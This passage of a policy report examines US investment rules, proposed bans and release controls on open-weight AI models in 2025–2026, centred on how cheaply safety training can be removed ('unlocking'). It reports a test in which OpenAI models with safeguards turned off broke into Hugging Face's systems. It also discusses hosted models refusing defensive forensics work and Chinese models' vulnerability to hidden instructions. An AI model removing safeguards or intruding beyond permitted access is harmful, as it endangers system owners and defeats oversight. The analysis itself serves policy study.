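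The rule covers purchases of shares in private companies, some loans that convert into shares, joint ventures, new subsidiaries and some stakes in foreign investment funds. It generally exempts shares traded on a stock exchange. An American can therefore usually buy listed shares in Alibaba, which publishes the Qwen models, but may not be able to invest in a private company that does the same work.

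### Tests of use and tests of size

Whether an AI investment is banned or only requires notice depends on what the company's system is for and how much computing power was used to train it.

| Feature of the AI system | Investment banned | Notice required |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | Designed only for this, or the company intends it | Designed for this among other uses |
| Government intelligence or mass surveillance | Designed only for this, or the company intends it | Designed for this among other uses |
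| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or control of robots | No ban on this ground | The company intends it |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²³ operations |
| Training compute, using mainly biological sequence data | More than 10²⁴ operations | More than 10²³ operations |

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Biological sequence data records the order of the building blocks in DNA or proteins. The lower limit in the last row therefore applies to specialised biology models, not to a chatbot trained on some biology textbooks.

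A system needs to meet only one of these tests. If it meets one in each column, the ban applies.

The use tests can miss the danger from unlocking. A Chinese company might publish a chat model for office work, trained to refuse requests for help with weapons. If someone unlocked a copy a year later and used it to plan an attack, the use tests still wouldn't apply, because the company neither designed nor intended the model for that purpose. The company could even cite the safety training as evidence of its peaceful intentions, although anyone with the weights could cheaply remove that training.

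This gap follows from the Treasury's stated aim, which was to cover investments in AI with possible national security consequences but not in purely civilian products. A general-purpose model doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the same weights can help with both a school essay and a break-in.

The compute thresholds apply to a general-purpose model whether its refusals are strong, weak or absent, so they also cover a base model, which has no safety training to remove.

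### A worked example

The standard estimate of training compute needs one adjustment here, because many large Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token:

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

These models consist of numerous sections, only a few of which work on any given token, so the active number is much smaller than the total. Moonshot AI gives about a trillion parameters for Kimi K2, of which 32 billion are active, and 15.5 trillion tokens of training text:

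6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion = 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations

K2's training compute is 30 times the threshold for notice but less than a third of the threshold for a ban. If K2 were Moonshot's largest model and the company had no military or surveillance customers in mind, an American fund could have bought a stake and reported it afterwards.

Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters in total, is harder to place. Assume that it uses the same share of them for each token as K2 does, which would make about 90 billion active. Assume also that Moonshot trained it on the same amount of text:

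6 × 90 billion × 15.5 trillion = 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations

On these assumptions, an investment in Moonshot would still be legal. If the company used 30 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.6 × 10²⁵ and the rule would ban the investment. The ban would start at about 18.5 trillion tokens. The estimate leaves out later training, such as rewarding the model for correct answers, which would raise the total.

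An investor might therefore need a developer's private records to know whether a deal is legal. The Treasury holds investors responsible for what they could have learned through a "reasonable and diligent inquiry". When facts are hard to establish, it suggests that investors ask the company for a contractual assurance.

Distillation, in which a developer transfers knowledge from one model to another, complicates the sum further because the US Treasury counts the computing behind both models. If Moonshot distilled American models to make K3, as a White House official has alleged, a literal reading of the rule would add their training compute to K3's total, which would probably take it past 10²⁵. An investor would struggle to do that calculation, since Moonshot would have little reason to admit the distillation and American developers rarely publish their training compute.

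### When removing safeguards counts as development

Several companies that build products on other companies' models worried that the rule would treat all such companies as AI developers. The Treasury replied that merely using someone else's model does not make a company a developer, but designing or substantially modifying one does. It gave "removing security measures or safeguards" as its example of a substantial modification.

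A start-up in Shenzhen might download Meta's largest Llama 3 model, remove its refusals and sell a chatbot based on it. By the Treasury's account, the start-up would have developed an AI system, and the Treasury expects companies that derive one system from another to count the computing used to train both. Training that Llama model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the start-up would appear to be above the threshold for a ban, even if its own training used less than a millionth of that amount. If it started from the 70-billion-parameter version, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, its investors would only have to give notice.

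Unlocking a published model could never have made it subject to export controls under the abandoned category for model weights, because unlocking adds far too little training. The investment rule sets no minimum amount of added training, so a small change to a large model can be enough for the rule to apply.

The rule has an exception for companies that customise or fine-tune another developer's model strictly for their own internal, non-commercial purposes. The exception does not apply if the purpose is military, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or if the model is for digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore fine-tune Llama to sort its own invoices without triggering the rule, but it would lose the exception if it unlocked Llama to build a tool for attacking networks, even if only its own staff used the tool.

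It is less clear whether the exception would apply if the manufacturer removed the refusals for a harmless internal reason, for example because it makes chemicals and the model kept refusing its questions. The exception ought to apply, since unlocking is usually a kind of fine-tuning, but the Treasury does not discuss this case in its explanation.

A bigger gap is that a company doesn't have to modify a model itself, because people have already published thousands of unlocked ones. If the Shenzhen start-up built its chatbot around one of those unchanged, its customers would get the same answers, but this part of the rule wouldn't apply because the start-up wouldn't be developing a model. The rule also wouldn't cover the person who unlocked the model, unless they had ties to China and wanted American investment.

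### What commenters wanted

The Treasury received 60 letters about its 2023 outline, many from business associations, and more than 40 about the 2024 draft. In summarizing the comments on how to define an AI system, it mentions no request to cover models because they were easy to unlock. These commenters mostly wanted a narrower definition. Some said the draft did not separate dangerous products from harmless ones, and one asked for an exclusion for medical AI. The Treasury's remark about removing safeguards was part of its answer to these complaints, so the Treasury was limiting the rule's breadth, not responding to fears about unlocking.

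The Treasury kept its broad definition, arguing that a product built on an AI model could contribute to China's military or surveillance abilities just as the model itself could. But it added the explanation of what counts as modification and the exception for internal use to reassure companies that only use AI.

One commenter instead asked the Treasury to confirm that the thresholds applied to all the computing behind a system. Otherwise, a developer might combine several smaller models, or train one on what another had learned, and stay nominally below the limit. The Treasury agreed, and the rule about adding up the computing comes from its reply.

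Investors objected on more practical grounds: Chinese companies might refuse to answer questions, much of the public information was not in English, and venture capital deals move too quickly for long investigations. They asked for a guarantee that they would not be punished if they followed a fixed list of checks. The Treasury declined, but said it would consider all the circumstances when judging an investor's efforts. Among other critics, one called the whole idea contrary to free and fair trade, another wanted to drop the notice requirement, and a third cited a think tank report that recommended a proportionate rule aimed at the riskiest deals.

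These objections are stronger against any investment rule based on how easily a model can be unlocked. An investor can ask a company how much text it used for training. To find out how easily someone could remove a model's refusals, the investor would have to hire specialists to attack it, and the answer could change when a new method appeared. A fund might reasonably conclude that almost every open-weight model was easy to unlock and treat the rule as a ban on investing in all of them.

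The rule originally relied on a 1977 emergency powers law that does not let the president restrict the export of "informational materials", and one commenter objected that the Treasury was really trying to control access to expertise and professional contacts. The Treasury replied that the rule covers financial transactions, and that giving a Chinese company access to experts or contacts is not one. The rule is therefore easier to defend than a licence requirement for publishing weights, because buying a stake in a company is not publication. But an American who cannot invest in a Chinese developer can still introduce it to engineers and customers, even though such introductions are among the benefits the government was worried about.

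### The 2025 statute and the 2026 proposal

Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* says that the COINS Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act, gives the Treasury until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations. The existing regulations stay in force until then.

The Treasury published its draft on 22 October 2026, and the public has until 7 December to comment. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the draft would ban investment in covered companies that develop any AI system. It would remove the tests of use and training compute, along with the option to make an AI investment and report it afterwards. The draft calls AI systems "super intelligence systems", following an executive order that renamed AI, but the term includes ordinary AI.

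The Treasury chose the ban. The Act lets it ban investment in some technologies and require notice for others, and a chart by the law firm Pillsbury lists AI systems under both. The Treasury could therefore have kept two levels of restriction.

Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* gives a reason for dropping the thresholds: AI is advancing too fast for any single measure to separate advanced models from the rest. This reason has some merit, because developers keep fitting the same abilities into smaller models. A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations today may do more than one above that threshold could two years ago. But the draft doesn't replace compute with a better measure of danger. Rhodium Group reads the draft's definition as including anything that runs on a model, from software agents to humanoid robots and self-driving cars. A robot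 vacuum maker could face the same ban as a developer that publishes a model capable of attacking a company network.

The draft would also cover more countries. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia alongside China, and notes that the Treasury added biotechnology to the fields named in the Act. The draft would also cover companies based elsewhere if a Chinese person or organisation can direct their management. Rhodium Group connects this provision with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved its legal home to Singapore. When the American fund Benchmark invested in Manus, the Treasury struggled to justify a review under the existing rule.

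However, Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the proposal would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Removing a model's refusals costs well under $50,000, and nobody needs a foreign investor to pay for it.

If the Treasury adopts the draft, investment restrictions will no longer depend on whether a Chinese company has published its weights, how easily others can unlock its models, or whether it has removed the safeguards from someone else's. The new rule would close some of the gaps described above, including the one for general-purpose models below the compute threshold. It would also give Chinese developers no reason to improve their safeguards, because a company that filtered dangerous biology out of its training data would face the same restrictions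 on American investment as one that had done nothing.

### What denying capital can do

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up military technology "just as surely as technology transfer can." This is plausible for a start-up that needs to rent thousands of processors, because if it raises less money, it may train a smaller model or train the same one later.

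A delay could have some value even for models that anyone will eventually be able to download, because it would lengthen the lead that hosted models give defenders. If an investment ban delayed the next strong Chinese open-weight model by two months, companies would have two more months to fix flaws in their software.

This benefit depends on the ban slowing every capable developer. If it delayed Moonshot but another Chinese company published an equally good model on time, criminals would use that one and the two months would be lost. Several Chinese developers have other sources of money. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for DeepSeek's early models, including R1. Alibaba can finance Qwen from its shopping and cloud businesses. Investors in Europe or the Gulf can also replace Americans in a funding round, so Rhodium Group expects the US government to press its trading partners to adopt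 similar rules.

There is little public evidence of how much the existing rule has slowed anyone. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notices in the programme's first 21 months, covering semiconductors as well as AI, so some American money was still reaching these industries. The notices do not record the deals that investors abandoned or never considered, which is where any deterrent effect would appear. They also do not show how Chinese companies raised money instead. Moonshot released K2 and K3 while the rule was in force, so the rule did not prevent it from training or publishing large models, though it may have delayed them.

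A complete ban would also deprive the government of some information. When the Treasury introduced the notice requirement, it argued that the reports would show how much Americans were investing and in what, and would help it make later decisions. Under the draft, it would receive no more reports of new AI deals from investors who obey the law. American investors would also lose influence. A fund with a seat on a developer's board can argue for testing a model before its release, although it might not do so, and others might not listen.

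The main weakness of investment rules against unlocking is that they depend on where a company is and who controls it. An American or French developer could publish a model as capable as Kimi K3, with refusals as easy to remove, and American investors could finance it freely. An unlocked copy would be just as useful to a criminal. The rules make more sense as a way to slow China's technological progress, which is the government's stated purpose. Even for that purpose, they can affect only models that a developer has not yet trained or published.

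## What would controls cost open-weight development, and would they work?

In July 2026 the US government considered restricting Chinese open-weight models after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Most of the large American AI companies joined the public dispute over what drawbacks restrictions would have and whether they would work.

Much of that argument treats two policies as one. A release control would stop American developers from publishing certain weights without a licence. A use ban would stop Americans from running, hosting or buying models that foreign developers have already published. In July, officials mostly discussed use bans and ways to punish Chinese developers, whereas people who worry about unlocking usually want a release control. Several objections are much stronger against one policy than the other.

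### What officials considered

Moonshot released K3 on its own service on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. Caixin Global reports that K3 ranked third in the world on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also cheaper than its American rivals, and American companies were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

Parts of the administration had wanted to act long before K3 appeared. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several proposals from 2025 that officials opposed to regulation blocked. In June 2026 a panel from several departments approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*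 (2026).

K3 revived the idea. According to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries spent weeks debating what to do. After an outcry from technology companies, they turned to making American models more competitive. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation.

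| Option | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Require a licence to send the developer American items | No new listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| Sanctions | Stop Americans from doing business with the developer | Officials threatened them in July 2026, then backed off |
| Ban on cloud deals | Stop American cloud companies from dealing with the developer | Officials backed off after the outcry |
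| Liability for hosts | Make companies that host Chinese models guarantee security and pay for breaches | Officials dropped it in 2025 |
| Supply-chain rules | Restrict Chinese open models as a security risk | The Commerce Department drafted rules in 2025, but officials dropped them |
| Purchasing bans | Keep the models out of federal agencies | Congress had bills pending in October 2026 |

An Entity List entry might have achieved less than officials hoped, because the list governs what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it. Axios nevertheless describes an entry as a way to cut off American access to a developer's models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, is already on the list. American companies have still used its models, and two popular American coding tools have incorporated them.

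K3's licence could have extended the reach of sanctions. Anyone can run the model for their own purposes without paying, but a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must make an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to it. The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud company exceeds that figure. It also cites a former Biden administration official who doubts that courts would let the government ban Americans from downloading a free model, since the law may exempt a download as a transfer of information. The government could much more easily forbid a contract with Moonshot, because that is plainly a business deal.

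The Commerce Department could also reach hosts through its supply-chain powers. In 2024 it used them to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. The department didn't have to show that the software worked badly. Just Security suggests that it could treat Moonshot the same way if it found similar ties in China.

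### Theft was the main complaint

When officials threatened Moonshot in July, they talked mostly about theft, not safeguards. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. Kratsios also defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open AI development. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction would let the government punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

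China's commerce ministry replied that the American actions lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some Americans also doubted that distillation explained K3's performance, including Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Uren (2026) quotes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Ball's view carries some weight because distillation would have been a convenient explanation for an American rival.

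Whether the distillation accusation is true matters little for unlocking, because K3 would be just as easy to unlock and just as useful to a criminal if Moonshot had trained it entirely on its own data. Action against distillation can help only indirectly, by delaying the next strong Chinese model, and American developers can do part of that themselves. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new defences had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude by 90 to 99 percent. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The White House adviser David Sacks suggested that defences like these could reduce the need for government intervention.

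The government's main step that autumn was the November rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rule and the American companies' defences were delaying flagship Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July, three days before Moonshot published K3's weights, 25 organisations signed Nvidia's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike, the French developer Mistral, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. By 28 July, according to Caixin Global, the list had grown to 132 and included Amazon, Google and OpenAI, though Anthropic did not sign.

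The letter compares open weights with the open-source software that now runs most of the internet. It argues that open models let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, create competition, and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security." It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and doesn't mention China.

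On 27 July, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greater fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. That government could keep its model secret, so barring American businesses from using Chinese open weights would not prevent this. He also fears that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but points out that a ban on use would bind legitimate American businesses, which are unlikely to be the attackers.

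Amodei agreed with the letter about access and customer control, and partly about competition. But Amodei did not agree that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. The reply's main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument is stronger for hacking, because defenders can sometimes fix a flaw within days.

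Both sides oppose use bans, although their public quarrel suggested more disagreement. They differ more on release. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. If a government barred developers from publishing models that failed, the tests would become a release control. That would presumably be among the restrictions the letter warns against, at least until someone had demonstrated the harm.

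### Copies that no government can reach

K3's published files take up 1.56 terabytes, or 1.56 × 10¹² bytes. A fast office connection carries 10⁹ bits a second, and a byte is eight bits:

1.56 × 10¹² × 8 ÷ 10⁹ ≈ 12,500 seconds

That is about three and a half hours, so thousands of people in dozens of countries could have had a complete copy on the day of release. Just Security favours restricting some Chinese models but concedes that a ban cannot recall copies already on people's computers.

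The best reply is that few people can run K3 themselves. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars in hardware to run at full capacity. Most users therefore rely on cloud companies, which governments can regulate within their own territory.

A use ban aimed at hosts could therefore change how most American businesses use K3, but it would do much less to prevent misuse. An American cloud company can monitor its customers and close their accounts, so a criminal already takes a risk by using one. If the ban drove K3 off American servers, the criminal could rent access from a foreign host that monitors its customers less, or rent processors and run a copy on them, so the ban might even remove some of the monitoring that now exists.

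The objection is weaker against a release control, which applies before anyone has a copy. The control's value depends on how soon someone else publishes an equivalent model. In the earlier invented example of marginal risk, a new unlocked model led to 15 extra attacks a year. If the government stopped an American developer from publishing that model and a Chinese company released an equally capable one six months later, the control would prevent seven or eight attacks, or none if the Chinese model came out the same week.

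### Would users move to Chinese models?

People who oppose release controls often argue that they would push the world's open-model users to Chinese models. American open-weight models are popular. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The number of users may be smaller, because one company's automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, but the figure still suggests that many users would need an alternative if American developers stopped publishing weights.

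Some companies have already moved to foreign models without any control on American weights. An analyst interviewed by Fortune (2026) says cost is the biggest reason, and that the administration's unpredictable approach to AI makes things worse. Leaving American releases uncontrolled would therefore not be enough to keep these users.

The shift has drawbacks beyond lost sales. Just Security reports that, in CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 was as much as 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. American government tests have found Chinese models more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the text they read. Chinese models also repeat official positions, such as denying the Tiananmen Square massacre. A release control that pushed more companies towards these models could create new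 security problems.

Supporters of a release control can answer that it would not have to cover most American open models, since the strongest open models are now Chinese. The American start-up Reflection AI released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. It has 501 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as K3. Size is only a rough guide to ability, but a control limited to models clearly more dangerous than anything already public would probably not cover Beam. It would apply when an American developer was about to publish a model far more capable than K3, and users denied that model would still have all the existing ones.

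This answer works better for today's users than for future investment. Nvidia has put about $800 million into Reflection AI, according to Zhou. An investor might hesitate to put that much into a company if the government could forbid it to publish its best model. So even a control that never blocked a release could reduce the number of ambitious American open models.

A use ban would move users in the opposite direction, at least in the United States. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying there is "a huge overlap" between the best open-source models and the best Chinese ones. American companies would lose most of the strongest open models, while competitors in Europe and Asia would keep them. Some American companies would switch to American open models and others to hosted models, which cost more.

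### Defenders and researchers

Hugging Face had already shown how a Chinese model could help an American defender. In early July 2026, OpenAI turned off safeguards to test its models' hacking ability, and during the test the models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what had happened.

Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading hosted models for its investigation. Its requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers. With AI, it did in hours what would usually take days, and neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left its systems.

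A later technical report from Hugging Face identified the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and said that they "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026). This supports the main claim in the press coverage, that a defender turned to a Chinese open model after American hosted ones refused. But advocates of open weights tend to leave out that Hugging Face, in its original disclosure, did not regard the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

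Hugging Face depends on open models for its business and signed the July letter, so it had some reason to publicise the story. Still, its account fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 did not refuse technical hacking tasks. The model was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle attack code, and it would be just as useful to an attacker for the same reason. Hugging Face did not mention unlocking the model in its disclosure.

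Hosting companies could solve part of the problem by giving approved defenders a model with fewer safeguards, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Hugging Face would probably qualify. A small business might not, and if it applied only after discovering a break-in, the attack could be over before it was approved. OpenAI's models were active against Hugging Face for about five days. Approved access also would not have kept the credentials on Hugging Face's own computers.

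A use ban could have stopped Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. An American release control would not have affected a Chinese model, and even a worldwide one might have left GLM-5.2 available, since better hosted models already existed. In this case a weaker model was enough to analyse an attack by stronger ones, and that may be true of a good deal of defensive work, though the letter is right that defenders may sometimes need models comparable to the attacker's.

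How much a control would hinder researchers also depends on which models it covers. Studying how to remove safeguards or make them last requires changing a model's weights, so most experiments have used open-weight models. These were usually small, far below the threshold at which a sensible control would start. Such a control would hinder research on the largest models, where there is already little evidence about how easily safety training can be removed. Developers could give outside researchers special access to unpublished weights, but developers would then decide who gets to test their claims.

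### Power in fewer hands

Several companies can download the same open-weight model and compete to run it cheaply, whereas customers of a closed model have to accept the developer's price and terms or switch to another model. Sacks described Anthropic and OpenAI as already "a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and accused them of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. The July letter adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The June export order had already left Anthropic's customers without Fable for 18 days, during which a company running a downloaded model would have carried on working.

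However, open weights spread control less than this suggests. Many companies can run an open-weight model, but very few can train one as large as K3, and those few can change their terms. Moonshot made hosts sign agreements for K3 that it had not required for earlier Kimi models. Alibaba has experimented with offering the most advanced version of Qwen only through its own cloud. A market that depends on a few developers continuing to give away their best models is already fairly concentrated.

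A release control limited to dangerous models would also leave competition among models below the limit unaffected. But as models improved, more of the valuable work might require models above the limit. If companies came to need highly capable models for programming, and those models were also good at hacking, a control written for safety would protect the few developers with strong hosted models from open-weight competition. This seems to be the most lasting economic cost of a release control, and exempting small models would not remove it.

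A use ban would have the same effect immediately. Amodei acknowledges that it would protect American AI companies, including Anthropic, from competition.

Companies on every side have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* notes that a company's business model can help predict its position. Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model people want to run. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were both preparing to go public, although OpenAI eventually signed the letter. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the New York Times that the dispute was mostly about money and market power. These interests do not make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to rely on outside tests rather than the companies' predictions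 about safety.

### Independence for other countries

A government or bank outside the United States and China may want a model that neither country can switch off. The June controls gave other countries reason to worry, since Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the models it was testing, while a downloaded model would have kept running. The letter mostly presents having control over a model as a benefit to American organisations, but two of the first signers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, are European.

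Under a release control, these countries would lose the best American models that they could run themselves, and Chinese developers would gain some goodwill. The analyst in Fortune notes that cheap open models already help China present itself as the responsible power, providing public goods to developing countries.

Supporters of controls can reply that downloading a model makes a country only partly independent. The country still needs the computers to run a large model, and the US government licenses exports of the most advanced chips. It also can't count on getting the next version, because the developer or its government may decide not to publish it. But a downloaded copy guarantees that the country keeps the model's current abilities, which no hosted service can guarantee.

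An American ban on using Chinese models would affect other countries less, because their companies could still download the models. The main exception would be foreign customers of American cloud providers, because those providers might have to stop serving the models abroad too.

### Small developers and licences

Large companies have export lawyers and can wait for a licence, but a university group or a five-person start-up may have neither the money for lawyers nor the time to wait. A licensing system that applied to every model would probably stop many small developers from releasing open-weight models, whether or not those models were dangerous.

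The usual answer is to exempt small developers. In his reply, Amodei supports recent industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and academia, from all testing. Few small developers could afford to train a model like K3 in any case.

But many of them build on models that someone else trained, so the effect on them depends heavily on how the law treats modified versions. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba. Zhou explains that it would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, for example by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would go further for civilian agencies by covering software that merely relies on a restricted model. Under that bill, a start-up that built a scheduling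 program on Alibaba's Qwen could not sell it to a government hospital. These are purchasing rules, so the start-up could still sell to everyone else, but a broader ban on use with the same definitions would close its whole American market.

Regulators would face a similar choice with a release control. If every modified version of a licensed model needed its own licence, thousands of small developers would have to apply. If small modifications were exempt, the exemption would also cover unlocked copies, because unlocking takes so little training. The simplest solution is to assume that somebody will unlock the model, and put the whole burden of licensing on the company that wants to publish the original. Small developers could then modify any licensed model without needing a licence of their own.

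### If Beijing limited Chinese releases

It is no longer safe to assume that Chinese developers will keep publishing their best models, and the claim that an American release control would be pointless depends on that assumption. Potkin (2026), in *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, reported on 7 July that China's commerce ministry had been meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Officials discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and more open. They also raised the possibility of treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as national security offences. The limits might apply only to future models, and Potkin's sources did not know when or whether they would take effect.

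Such limits might resemble those Chinese legal experts proposed in a discussion in May. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while the government would review the security of more advanced ones. Developers could not publish the most sensitive models at all, or could offer them only inside China.

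Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government can stop a company from releasing weights, so he concludes that officials did not consider K3 an unacceptable risk. Open releases bring China attention and foreign users, and they help developers that lack the chips to serve everyone themselves. In a July speech, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for AI to be open source but also to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two. He thinks fear of dissidents is unlikely to cause a crackdown, because the government already watches its domestic internet closely, but he finds it entirely possible that hacking threats to Chinese interests will cause one. Uren expects the frequent release of highly capable open models to end before long.

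Beijing's October proposal on exports of AI hacking tools did not settle the matter.

To see why this matters for American policy, suppose that developers in both countries are ready to publish equally capable models, and that nobody elsewhere can. Using the same invented figure as before, one such model leads to 15 extra attacks a year once someone has unlocked it, and a second adds nothing:

| | Chinese developers publish | Chinese developers hold back |
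|---|---|---|
| American developers publish | 15 extra attacks | 15 extra attacks |
| American developers hold back | 15 extra attacks | 0 extra attacks |

An American release control prevents all 15 attacks if Chinese developers also hold back their models, and none if they publish them. A Chinese control depends on American developers in the same way. Each government therefore has more reason to restrict its own developers if it expects the other to do the same. Their motives could differ: if Beijing held models back to protect Chinese technology, criminals elsewhere would still have one fewer model to unlock. A rule that allowed release inside China would be less reliable, since one leaked copy could undo it.

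Chinese limits would also make an American control more harmful. A researcher in Nairobi or a security team in Ohio who could not get a new American model could now use a Chinese one. If neither country published its best models, they would have to rely on older weights or a hosted service. The objection that controls would not work is therefore strongest if Chinese releases continue, while the objections about research, competition and independence are strongest if those releases stop.

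## What rule could separate dangerous models from the rest?

A release control needs a test that decides which developers must get a licence before they publish a model's weights. The test could look at how much computing went into the model, how cheaply someone can remove its safety training, what it can do once that training is removed, or whether its developer can prove that a safeguard lasts, and each option would cover different models.

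### Four triggers and three invented models

Three hypothetical open-weight models all have ordinary safety fine-tuning. One is small enough to run on a phone. The other two are large and equally good at everyday work, but the developer of one filtered dangerous biology out of its training data.

| | Small | Large, ordinary | Large, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 5 × 10²² | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
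| Cost of unlocking | $1 | $500 | $500 |
| Accuracy on dangerous biology | 55% | 85% | 30% |
| Score once unlocked | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

The score is accuracy multiplied by compliance, a measure from FAR.AI. It assumes that each unlocked model complies with 95 percent of dangerous requests. The first two accuracy figures match what FAR.AI found for the smallest and largest Llama 3 models. A model that guessed would be 25 percent accurate.

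Now suppose a regulator requires a licence on one of these grounds:

| Trigger | Small | Large, ordinary | Large, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ operations | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| Unlocking costs under $1,000 | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Score above 0.6 once unlocked | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| No proof of a durable safeguard | Licence | Licence | Probably no licence |

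Only the ordinary large model could help an attacker much with biology. Testing what models can do after their safety training is removed is the only approach that flags this model but not the other two.

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to measure. A developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before starting it, and an auditor can check the figure against processor records and cloud bills. The Commerce Department judged compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance when it wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. In June 2026, Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Quartz (2026) reported.

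Training compute becomes a worse proxy for danger as developers learn to build capable models with less of it. Anthropic itself points out that distillation needs much less computing than training from scratch, so a developer who distils a rival's model can stay under the threshold with a model that the rule should cover. Ordinary progress in training efficiency has the same effect. Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network, but by the earlier rough estimate of 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, it would fall below a threshold of 10²⁵.

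A compute threshold also treats the two large models alike, so it gives developers no reason to filter their training data. It works better for deciding which models to test than which to restrict.

### The cost of unlocking

Evaluators would measure the cost of unlocking a model by attacking it and recording the cost of the cheapest method that removed its refusals and left its abilities intact. The true cost might be lower, because there could be a cheaper method that no one had found yet.

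A more basic problem is that the price of unlocking a model depends mostly on its size, because altering a larger model takes more processors. In the example, all three models cost less than $1,000 to unlock, so all three need a licence. If the regulator found this too broad and lowered the limit to $100, the rule would exempt both large models but still cover the one that runs on a phone.

The developer of the ordinary large model could also avoid the rule by publishing only a base model, which has no refusals to remove. The regulator might close this gap by treating every base model as free to unlock. The rule would then cover even tiny ones that students train for coursework, so the regulator would still need another test to find the dangerous ones.

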